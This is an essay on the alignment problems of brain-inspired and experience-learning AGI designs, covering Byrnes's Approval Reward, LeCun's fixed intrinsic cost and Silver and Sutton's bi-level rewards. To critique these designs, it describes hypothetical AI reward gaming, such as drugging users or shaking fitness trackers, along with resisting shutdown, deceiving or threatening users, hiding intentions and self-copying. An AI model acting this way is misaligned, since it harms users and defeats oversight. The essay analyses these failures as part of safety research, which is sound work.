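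In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) says the most important of these drives is one he calls Approval Reward. Suppose a man and his friend Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. His brain produces positive reward if Zoe seems pleased and negative reward if she seems upset, so he comes to want her to like him and what he does. The reward then extends to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and he only imagines her opinion. Byrnes thinks this happens thousands of times a day in most people. It leads them to seek status and avoid blame, but also to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

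Byrnes uses this to explain why ruthless AI sounds so implausible. He thinks someone who accepts discomfort now to buy a car in three months is usually rewarded immediately by pride in a plan that friends would admire. People are so used to this immediate reward that they distrust anyone who follows a long plan without it. When someone takes a well-paid job to give the money away, many assume that the person really wants the salary and status. An AI that takes an unpopular first step purely for its distant results would be normal for a planning algorithm, but people have rarely met anyone who acts that way.

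He argues that the same drive holds institutions together. If 99% of police officers and judges take pride in being honest, they can find and remove the other 1%. He expects that no AGI would, by default, follow rules for their own sake, so a government couldn't rely on AGIs to police each other as people do.

Sociopaths are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make people kind. They are weaker evidence against the idea that upbringing matters, since an innate drive might need a particular kind of childhood to have its usual effects. The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes as the source of Approval Reward is still a hypothesis.

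Advocates of shard theory, an account of how people come to value things, are more hopeful. They think values form through a fairly simple process that already resembles how language models are trained, with a lot of prediction and a little reinforcement learning. One advocate, who in 2023 put the chance of doom at about 5%, used ice cream as an example. People have innate circuits that reward sugar, fat and salt, so someone who tries ice cream gets the reward and starts to seek out more. Without the reward they would never have acquired the taste, so the advocate argued that developers can avoid bad values by not rewarding bad actions. The advocate admitted that this wouldn't be easy but thought it needed no new kind of AI. Powerful AIs would also learn mostly from human text, which should make their minds more like ours.

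Byrnes finds existing explanations of human kindness, including this one, wrong or too vague. He could accept most of the ice cream story, though, because it traces a taste to an innate reward. The two sides disagree about what happens when developers can't tell which actions are bad. Someone who never eats ice cream gets no reward from it, but an AI that cheats without being noticed is rewarded for cheating. The point about human text would help only if developers trained the new kind of AI to imitate that text, as Greenblatt expects.

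### A reward that depends on thoughts

Byrnes expects that if a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, the robot will learn a desire to be noticed following them, since that is what earned the reward. He thinks Approval Reward works differently because it responds to thoughts, and he calls this kind of reward function "non-behaviorist". For example, a man who considers stealing from Zoe pictures her reaction and feels ashamed before he takes anything, even if she would never find out.

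An AGI with human-like social drives would need a way for a simple innate circuit to detect what a complicated learner is thinking. Byrnes has suggested that in people the amygdala learns to decode some of the cortex's activity and turns it into signals that affect the reward. He thinks the genome specifies compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, and he wants to find out what those lines are.

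Such a reward could also change how an AI regards its own goals. Normally, wanting something matters mainly because it makes getting it more likely, so an AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that and to resist anyone who would change its mind. Approval Reward can make the desire itself feel good or bad. It lets people want candy and wish they didn't, or welcome a change in their values that their friends would admire. Byrnes thinks it also explains why people trying to help someone usually stop if that person dislikes the help.

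By the end of 2025, Byrnes had no working design. He compared that year's research to wading through waist-deep mud, though he had reached "a noticeably different part of the mud". He had two rough plans. One would give an AGI particular desires directly, such as following the law or inventing a better solar cell, but he worried that these desires wouldn't survive continual learning. The other would build human social instincts, or something inspired by them, into the reward function. Both plans had severe problems that he thought might have no solution.

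He worried most that, under the second plan, social instincts might keep an AGI kind only while it ran at human speed in a human society where no one has overwhelming power. A commenter on Byrnes's *6 reasons* described another weakness. The commenter had chosen a fictional type to replace the person whose approval they imagined. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones have hardly affected them since. It would probably be much easier for an AGI to change itself this way. Byrnes told another reader that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", but no proof that it couldn't work.

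His plan for 2026 was to work out what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do, which he said he didn't yet know. He also hoped to write outline code for reward functions and training environments, or to make progress towards proving that no solution exists. Even a successful design would have to compete with systems that were cheaper or easier to build.

### Why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

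Byrnes and Yudkowsky both expect the first superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough, but Byrnes thinks a breakthrough is more likely than Yudkowsky does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes part of this disagreement to how closely each expects AI development to resemble evolution. Evolution influenced human goals indirectly, in two stages. It shaped people's innate drives over many generations, and those drives then shaped what each person wants. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting the same two stages in AI. Byrnes expects only the second, because programmers will write the AI's innate drives themselves. They still don't know what to write, but he thinks one stage is probably easier to control than two.

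Byrnes and Yudkowsky also differ over whether a superintelligence could care about anything besides outcomes. Byrnes thinks it could have goals for the future and also care about how it acts. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, cares about how they act as well as what results from it, and may use all their intelligence to be a better friend. Byrnes takes Yudkowsky to expect a mind that cares only about outcomes, though he added a note that a commenter thought he had misread Yudkowsky.

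*Foom & Doom 2* considers three reasons to expect an AI that cares only about outcomes. First, such AIs might defeat the others. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence could prevent rivals from appearing without being so single-minded, as a million fast copies of John von Neumann could. Second, an AI's goals for the future might crowd out its other preferences as it reflects on them. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, because an AI will apply its intelligence to whatever it wants, including being a good friend. Third, training might favour whichever AI pursues reward most single-mindedly. This worries him, but he thinks the problem depends on behaviorist reward, and he hopes that a reward function that responds to the AI's thoughts would avoid it.

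If minds can keep mixed motives, designers have more targets to aim for. They wouldn't need to specify perfect values for an AI that will rule forever. They could, for example, build one that gives people time for a long period of reflection and then accepts whatever they decide. On this argument a solution may exist, but Byrnes still thinks catastrophe is much more likely than not.

### Who is building brain-inspired AI

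Hawkins set up the Thousand Brains Project as a non-profit in 2024. Its director, Viviane Clay, leads a small team building Monty, an open-source system made of identical learning modules. Each module is modelled on a cortical column, a unit of up to 100,000 neurons. Hawkins says the neocortex contains about 150,000 of these columns. According to an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Monty can learn an object from 14 views and then recognise it from new angles. At the time of the interview, it couldn't yet handle objects or model how they behave.

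The project relies on openness for safety. Clay, in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, argues that nobody can keep a powerful technology out of the wrong hands forever, so everyone should be able to study it and develop defences. Her team publishes its research meetings well before the ideas in them are built into Monty, to give safety researchers and policymakers a head start. She also says it is easy to see how the current version of Monty reaches its conclusions. A forum member replied that openness had already failed with face recognition and voice deepfakes, and that capable robots would mainly benefit whoever owns the factories. Clay agreed that openness wouldn't solve everything but said someone was bound to build intelligent machines.

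These measures make sense if Hawkins is right that the danger comes from how people use the technology. They do less about a machine that acquires bad motives from its reward. Byrnes asks researchers to keep key discoveries about the brain's algorithm secret. He also warns against relying on people's ability to read what a brain-like AGI has learned. Its model of the world could have millions of entries that change as it runs, and a company that paused to inspect them might lose to a competitor that didn't.

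The Astera Institute, a research organisation co-founded by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has far more money. It hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao to lead a programme on how the brain produces intelligence, with more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Two months later, George left DeepMind to run Astera's AGI research. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced more than $1 billion for that work over the next decade. He wrote that the safety problems of current AI remain unsolved and that the brain's principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but didn't explain how. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists research questions that include how an agent keeps learning, plans and works out which actions earned a reward, but not what the agent should find rewarding.

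Astera has also paid for Byrnes's research since August 2022. It is therefore funding both George's search for a brain-like learning algorithm and Byrnes's attempt to find a reward function that would make such an algorithm safe, but Byrnes had asked George to wait until someone had found that reward function.

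## Yann LeCun's planning machine with built-in objectives

Yann LeCun is the best-known language-model skeptic who is building a successor, and he expects people to keep it under control. He designed the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are now deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

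LeCun published his plan, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), five months before ChatGPT appeared, while he was still at Meta. In it, he asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems remain unreliable after millions of practice runs in simulators. He answers that the teenager already has a model of how the physical world works, so she knows what will happen if she takes a bend too fast and doesn't have to try it.

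### The parts of the machine

LeCun's machine has a perception module, which turns signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. An actor proposes actions, and a world model predicts an abstract summary of the states they would lead to, leaving out details like the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun calls this kind of network a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He thinks designing and training a good world model is the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

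What the machine wants depends on its cost module, which gives each state a number for how bad it is. The machine tries to keep this number low, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The number has two parts:

cost of a state = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost works like an animal's innate drives. Designers write it and nothing can change it afterwards, which LeCun considers necessary to stop the machine drifting towards bad behaviour. It is a weighted sum of separate terms. LeCun suggests that a robot's cost should rise when its battery runs low or something damages it, and fall when it meets a new situation, visibly affects its surroundings, receives praise, or perceives joy in people nearby.

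The critic learns from experience. A memory stores past states along with the intrinsic costs that followed them, and in the simplest version training reduces this error:

error = (intrinsic cost at a later time − critic's estimate now)²

Finally, a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. It directs perception to the relevant features of the scene and sets the weights on the costs, so that the machine can work on one subgoal at a time.

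Steven Byrnes accepts most of this as a plausible route to AGI. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) says he and LeCun share many assumptions about what such a machine will look like. Both expect it to have a learned world model, planning, and a small built-in part that shapes its motivations, and both think language models are the wrong route to AGI. LeCun presents his design as an alternative to learning from external rewards, but Byrnes classes it as model-based reinforcement learning, the type of AI whose safety he specialises in.

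The design differs in one way from the actor-critic learner described earlier, whose reward function responds only to what actually happens. LeCun's intrinsic cost can also score states that the world model predicts, so a built-in rule can reject a plan before the machine carries it out.

### One planning cycle

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a cup of hot tea to the living room, where a toddler is playing on the rug. LeCun's planning cycle has seven steps:

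1. Perception estimates where the robot, the cup, the furniture and the toddler are.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, such as walking straight across the rug.
3. The world model predicts the state after each movement.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds no better plan.
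6. The robot carries out the first movement or two, then starts a new cycle.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later help to train the critic.

Suppose the intrinsic cost is 1 for every moment the tea remains undelivered, plus 10 for hot liquid within the toddler's reach. The critic has learned that cups left at the edge of the table tend to spill later, so it adds 2 for leaving one there.

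| Plan | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Round the sofa, cup at the table's edge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Round the sofa, cup in the middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The robot goes round the sofa and puts the cup in the middle of the table. Without the rule about hot liquid, the route across the rug would have a cost of only 2, and the robot would choose it.

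Planning like this is slow, and the machine has only one world model, so it can plan only one task at a time. In LeCun's design, the machine therefore trains a second, faster system to reproduce the actions that planning has chosen. After delivering enough cups of tea, the robot could deliver one without planning, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

### Why LeCun expects it to stay under control

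A language model's good behaviour comes from training, and a clever prompt can sometimes get round it. LeCun's machine plans by choosing the actions with the lowest cost, and its designers can include guardrails in the built-in part, called the intrinsic cost. His paper suggests, for example, a high cost for wielding dangerous tools. A user couldn't remove a guardrail through conversation, because neither conversation nor further training can alter the intrinsic cost. The machine would also cause fewer accidents while learning, since it could simulate a dangerous action instead of trying it.

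LeCun compares AI safety to aviation safety, in which engineers made aircraft reliable by improving them step by step. He doesn't claim that AI engineers will get everything right at the first attempt. A sympathetic reader likened the work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers can understand and test each component separately but need years of further testing to learn how the components behave together on real roads.

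LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want to take control. In an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, he argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. The article says people have that drive because of how they evolved, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Jeff Hawkins makes a similar argument about the "old brain".

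The guardrails are the strongest part of this case, and they offer an answer to Byrnes's later argument that penalties teach an AI to avoid getting caught. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input from the machine's own predictions, not from the overseers. If it could detect theft in those predictions, it could penalise a theft that nobody else would discover.

The design still leaves two ways around a guardrail. The fast system acts without using the cost module, so in an unfamiliar situation it might do something that planning would have ruled out. The configurator sets the weights on the costs and, unless designers prevent it, could set a guardrail's weight to zero. Engineers could probably fix both problems by checking fast actions too and locking some of the weights.

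The argument about evolution is weaker because it applies only to wanting power for its own sake, whereas Byrnes worries about a machine that seeks power because it is useful. If a robot has a built-in aversion to a low battery and predicts that its owners may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own electricity supply. Curiosity can have the same effect, as Byrnes argued against Hawkins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off.

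Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list of drives wouldn't solve this. Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any other useful goal would raise the same problem. He also doesn't think treating the machine well would be enough, because sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind. LeCun's list also includes a drive to have visible effects on the world, which seems closer to a desire for power than any of the three drives Byrnes discusses.

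### A cost for making people happy

LeCun expects some of the built-in costs to make the machine sociable. His paper describes these in only a few phrases, such as feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy". Byrnes had to guess how a programmer would code this, and he says LeCun may have meant something else.

In Byrnes's version, the programmers record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it, whether people nearby are experiencing joy, and whether anyone is in pain. The programmers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the robot, and train a network to predict that score for any frame. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high score lowers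 the cost.

Suppose each question has equal weight and the pain score is subtracted. A pleasant family dinner might get 7 for interaction, 6 for joy, 8 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 22. A capable planner would look for a plan that scores higher. Byrnes describes an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. That could get 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 for pain, for a total of 39.

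Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, but he doesn't say that the machine would certainly do this. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, however good it might feel. LeCun's design may make such a failure more likely, because the intrinsic cost can score an imagined scene directly, so the machine could predict a score of 39 without ever having drugged anyone. Direct scoring lets a guardrail reject a plan before the machine acts, but it also lets a badly written cost favour one.

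The programmers could add a further penalty of 30 for straps and needles, which would lower the score to 9, well below that of the family dinner. But the machine could put a drug in the tea instead, raising the score back towards 39. If the programmers then penalised drugs of every kind, the machine might discover that the network also gives high scores to films of happy people. Byrnes imagines it editing such films until some odd texture produces an extraordinarily high score, and watching the result on a loop. It might then resist anyone who tried to switch the film off. A penalty for ignoring orders to stop would give the machine a reason to obey any it heard, but it would also give it a reason to avoid hearing them.

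Each of these additions removes a bad plan, and a fairly short list might be enough for a robot that can only carry cups and fold laundry. A machine that could invent new drugs would have far more options, including many that nobody had thought to forbid.

Because the machine adds its costs together, a large enough benefit can also outweigh a guardrail. In the tea example, the penalty for carrying hot liquid past the toddler was 10. If the way round the sofa took 13 moments instead of 3, it would cost 13, and the robot would cross the rug at a cost of 12. Designers could avoid such trade-offs by making the rule absolute, so that the robot rejected any plan that broke it. They would then have to decide how small a risk of breaking the rule to ignore, since almost any route through a house with a toddler carries some risk. An absolute rule would still depend on a network to recognise when a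 plan breaks it.

Byrnes's technical objection is that the networks may get that kind of recognition wrong. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the machine has tried. Networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and planning makes this worse because the actor searches for the actions with the lowest estimated cost, even if the estimate is low only because a network made a mistake. In LeCun's preferred method, the program works backwards from the cost, through the world model, to find changes to the actions that would lower the cost. Researchers use much the same method to create adversarial examples, which nobody knows how to make networks reliably resist. One example is a photograph of a panda with tiny alterations that make a network mistake it for a gibbon.

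One possible remedy is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions to stop the machine from learning new things or doing research, which is what people would want it for.

### Replies from LeCun's side

LeCun has said that alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, will be manageable and easier than many people claim, but that discussing it is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. Byrnes anticipates a similar defence of the 2022 paper. Singling out the intrinsic cost may seem unfair, because the paper is a sketch and every part of it will turn out to be harder than it suggests.

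Byrnes answers by imagining a proposal to genetically engineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague phrases about how to make it care for people. He thinks any reader would want the project halted until someone had worked out how to do that. Working out how to make a machine care for people might also take a long time, and if researchers leave it until last, they could learn how to build a callous machine years before they know how to build a kind one. He thinks LeCun's sketch already contains enough detail for them to start on the problem.

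Byrnes and LeCun disagree about this step. Both would give the machine a fixed module that determines its basic drives. LeCun treats the module's contents as an engineering problem that developers can solve while they build the rest of the machine. Byrnes considers it an unsolved scientific problem and wants a solution before anyone builds the rest.

Some readers defended the design in the comments. One pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's abstract summaries rather than raw video. Byrnes granted that this might reduce the first recognition problem, though not the second, but said it could make the rating much harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of the two the machine is representing, and people can't easily tell that from its internal numbers. He was also confused about how a frozen cost could keep working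 as the world model kept learning, since the same numbers might come to mean something else.

Another commenter suggested making the world model learn very slowly. Its more abstract layers might change little over any five-year period, which would give people time to check that the costs still worked. This would help with the changing numbers, but the machine would lose much of its ability to build on its own discoveries, which is the ability Byrnes tests with the sealed box. The commenter later proposed training the machine on the outputs of a language model that plays an "exemplary actor", which would bring back imitation. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* also suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address Byrnes's objections.

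A third reader thought the programmers could train a network on all available video of human body language, then use it to estimate how a person would feel in any situation. The reader admitted that this wouldn't be enough to make the machine safe, but thought it made LeCun's idea less foolish than Byrnes had implied. Byrnes didn't object to starting from a network trained on lots of video, but said the hard problem lay elsewhere. A better network would recognise ordinary happiness more accurately, but the planner would still search for scenes that the network misjudged. These defenders may have found useful improvements, but they were mostly proposing changes to the design rather than showing that the original would be safe.

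### AMI Labs and LeCun's statements in 2026

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Its first funding round reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun said language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

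The company is developing world models based on JEPA, with industry as its first market. In a *Daedalus* interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had concentrated on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything", but that it is much harder to learn from than text. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his visit to Seoul in October, describes the technology as still in development. Nobody yet knows whether it can predict reliably and plan for itself in complicated real surroundings, so AMI's work can't yet settle whether LeCun is right about safety.

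On 1 October, *Fortune* published an interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini reports that he isn't worried "at all" about extinction, but uses "zero concerns" for his view of recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, including a hack by OpenAI's agents in July. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed them on badly designed sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He also called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded" and said that warnings of extinction frighten the public and are terrible marketing for the industry.

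LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but his explanation doesn't count against Byrnes, who expects a machine with a badly written cost function to do exactly what someone asked in a way they never intended. LeCun also said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, it is hard to be confident that they would write good objectives for a much more capable machine, which is a harder job than building a secure sandbox.

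*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun argued in Seoul on 12 October that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. AI can prove theorems, but robots still can't do household jobs that a ten-year-old manages without training. According to 金融界, he acknowledged that prompts can bypass a language model's restrictions and that further training can't fully control its behaviour. He expects objective-driven AI, his name for machines that plan to meet built-in goals, to do better because it could check safety constraints before acting. He said that engineers could build it, though it wouldn't be simple.

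That is more cautious than "zero concerns" sounds, though it doesn't explain how to write the constraints. In July, Byrnes (2026) had already warned in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* about ruthlessness in any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning, or by search and planning. LeCun's machine would choose its actions by planning, so the warning applies to it even if it never learns from an external reward.

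LeCun also told the Seoul audience that an AI takeover is science fiction. In a report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he says that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. His point about present AI doesn't address Byrnes's worry about a successor. But LeCun also said that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule over people. Byrnes thinks this could happen within two years of the new approach looking important.

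If LeCun is right about the pace, engineers will have time to find and correct faults in weak machines, as they did with aircraft. Byrnes doubts that the most serious faults would be so easy to correct, even if programmers could reproduce them on their own computers. A stronger planner will search more widely and is more likely to find plans that its built-in objectives score wrongly, whereas a stronger wind doesn't search for the weak point in a wing. A penalty that keeps a household robot from drugging the tea might therefore fail on a machine that can invent a drug its designers have never heard of.

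## David Silver and Richard Sutton's agents that learn from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton would let users keep correcting a machine's basic objectives, whereas LeCun would fix them permanently. Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, the method for training a critic described earlier, and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver, Sutton's former student, led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work at DeepMind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that the next generation of AI will learn mainly from the results of its own actions and become superhuman that way. Byrnes agrees with the prediction, but not with their plan for controlling what such an AI wants.

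### Why human data sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the "era of simulation", programs like AlphaZero discovered strategies no human had taught them, but only in closed worlds with a clear score. In the "era of human data", language models learned to do a huge range of tasks but could not discover things for themselves as the earlier programs had. The "era of experience" is supposed to combine that range with the ability to discover.

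Silver and Sutton think human data limits an AI partly because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. That text also lacks discoveries people haven't made yet, such as proofs of new theorems. Human judgment is another limit. In RLHF, people rate an answer without waiting to see whether it works, so a model isn't rewarded for a strategy whose value they don't recognise. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. People can still provide these, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty instead of judging the recipe.

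Silver and Sutton also imagine training an AI on human thought from earlier periods. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these earlier explanations by testing their ideas against the world, and they think an AI that doesn't do this would only repeat what people already believe.

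Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This shows how far an AI can go beyond its human examples when a computer can check the results, but not that developers should do without those examples. The AI systems that proved much harder theorems in 2026 also drew heavily on human text.

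Silver and Sutton's agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It could advise someone for years, and accept a setback now for a benefit later. It could run code, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. It would plan with a world model, which could predict, for example, how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if the agent recommended a gym or a health podcast. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, so the agent wouldn't have to reason in words.

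### A fitness goal in the training loop

Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurements that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and "likes". They accept that an agent pursuing only one of these wouldn't do whatever its users wanted. They suggest that a neural network should select and combine measurements to suit each user's goal, and that the user's feedback should adjust the network. They call this bi-level optimisation, in which the agent maximises the measurements at the lower level while a second learning process at the upper level changes how much each measurement counts, to make the user more satisfied.

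One of their examples is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness", which the network scores by heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, but a simple one would be:

reward = a × fall in resting heart rate + b × extra sleep + c × extra steps

Heart rate is in beats per minute, sleep in hours a night and steps in thousands a day, all compared with the user's starting level. Suppose a, b and c all begin at 1. With invented numbers, the loop might run like this:

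1. The agent's world model compares two plans. Late-evening runs would lower the heart rate by 2, cost an hour of sleep and add 6,000 steps. Lunchtime walks with an earlier bedtime would lower the heart rate by 1, add an hour of sleep and add 3,000 steps.
2. The runs score 2 − 1 + 6 = 7 and the walks score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so the agent recommends the runs.
3. The user goes running. The agent compares the readings from her fitness tracker with its predictions, and corrects its world model and critic.
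4. After a month, she is exhausted and gives the agent 3 out of 10.
5. The upper level raises b to 3 and lowers c to 0.5.
6. The runs now score 2 and the walks 5.5, so the agent recommends the walks. A month later, she gives it 8 out of 10.

Her two ratings were enough to redirect two months of learning, and she didn't have to know which plan was better or judge each piece of advice. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of independent learning.

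### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025) replied that April in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He asks what an agent far more capable than a fitness app would do to maximise such a reward. It could take the user's tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, force her to exercise forever on pain of death, or drug her so that she sleeps.

A shaker that registers two steps a second would add about 170,000 steps a day:

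| Plan | Reward at first | Reward after the user's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Evening runs | 7 | 2 |
| Lunchtime walks and early nights | 5 | 5.5 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 170 | 85 |

The upper level could set c to zero, so that steps no longer counted. Drugging the user to sleep eight extra hours would then score 24, still far more than the walks. Byrnes pictures a network that weighs 100 such measurements, and calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that every setting rewards something terrible, however cleverly the system chooses one. He admits that the paper's description is vague and that he may have misread it.

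The user would presumably complain about losing her tracker, and the upper level is meant to respond to complaints. Whether that helps depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. If it is trying to maximise its score under the present formula, a complaint threatens that score, so the agent has a reason to stop her from complaining. A footnote in the paper suggests that the user's feedback could instead be the agent's overall objective, but then the agent could get good feedback by deceiving or threatening her. Either way, the reward is behaviorist, since it ignores what the agent is thinking.

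Silver had discussed this danger on a DeepMind podcast. He said an AI that understood people's signals of distress and happiness would change course once its paperclip production began to upset them, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes was glad Silver recognised the problem but thought an agent could get more happiness signals by forcing people to give them, or by altering the people.

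Longer-term goals give an agent more reason to acquire power. If a user wants to learn Spanish over five years and the agent's reward is her exam result, the agent could steal money to bribe the examiner. Rewarding only the next hour's progress would remove much of this incentive, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main attraction of their agents.

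Engineers already deal with badly behaved agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. For example, when the boat in Coast Runners went in circles, they could have added rewards for passing points along the course. Byrnes expects this method to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the engineers' intervention, because the agent could then hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere.

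He adds that engineers would probably train away any early warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt at deception, and think they had solved the problem. So a long run of well-behaved products wouldn't reassure him. His position is consistent, but it means the ordinary track record of these agents can't easily count as evidence against it.

One commenter thought developers might have to solve reward gaming before reaching extreme capabilities, and would then have tools for alignment. In the same discussion, Byrnes said he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas, because flagrant lying is as easy to penalise as a wrong answer in mathematics. He stressed that he, Silver and Sutton were all thinking of future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

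### Adapting to concern and learning slowly

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also say that learning from experience has safety benefits that a fixed system lacks.

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent could notice when its behaviour worried or upset people, and change it. This would correct many ordinary mistakes, like the exhausting runs. But noticing distress doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to end it, and if the reward were based on the number of complaints, the agent would score as well by hiding the harm as by stopping it.

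People could also correct the reward itself. In the paper's version of the paperclip story, signs of human concern change the agent's goal before it uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise one another's targets when somebody games them. A manager can revise a salesman's targets because the salesman can't stop her. Byrnes also expects correction to work on agents that can't prevent it, but the comparison doesn't answer his objection about agents that can. Silver and Sutton write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but Byrnes asks only for some reason to believe that the agent wouldn't kill its users if it had the chance.

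The third benefit is that the real world is slow. Even if an AI designs a drug, testing it in patients still takes months or years, so physical experiments may limit how fast AI can improve itself. This is some evidence against Byrnes's forecast of superintelligence within two years, if the last steps depend on such experiments. It is weaker evidence against a takeover by hacking and threats, which wouldn't have to wait for new experiments. Many agents can also learn at once. Sutton hopes that digital minds will share what they learn, in which case a thousand of them could collect almost three years of experience in a day.

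Slow feedback delays people's corrections too. The user in the fitness example needed a month to find out that evening runs didn't suit her. If an agent can do serious damage within a month, a rating that takes that long will come too late to prevent it.

### Sutton on goals and language models

Sutton gave a fuller account of his views in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel (2025), in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. His main complaint is that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the model's weights, so the model isn't surprised in Sutton's sense. He also thinks "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction doesn't affect the world.

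Patel objected that a model that can win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that it has a goal of a kind, but said mathematics is closer to calculation, while an agent can only learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it. Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton said this didn't have to fail in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those whose methods improve with more computing. He had made this argument in his influential 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The argument is a generalisation from about 70 years of research, and he told Patel that it needn't hold for the next 70.

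Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. Patel answered that seal hunting in the Arctic has so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to learning by trial and error.

When Patel asked what a general agent's reward function would be, Sutton replied, "The reward function is arbitrary." It might be winning for a chess program or getting nuts for a squirrel, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. This correctly describes the algorithm, but Byrnes also gives it as the reason for his alarm, because nothing in the method itself will make an agent care about people.

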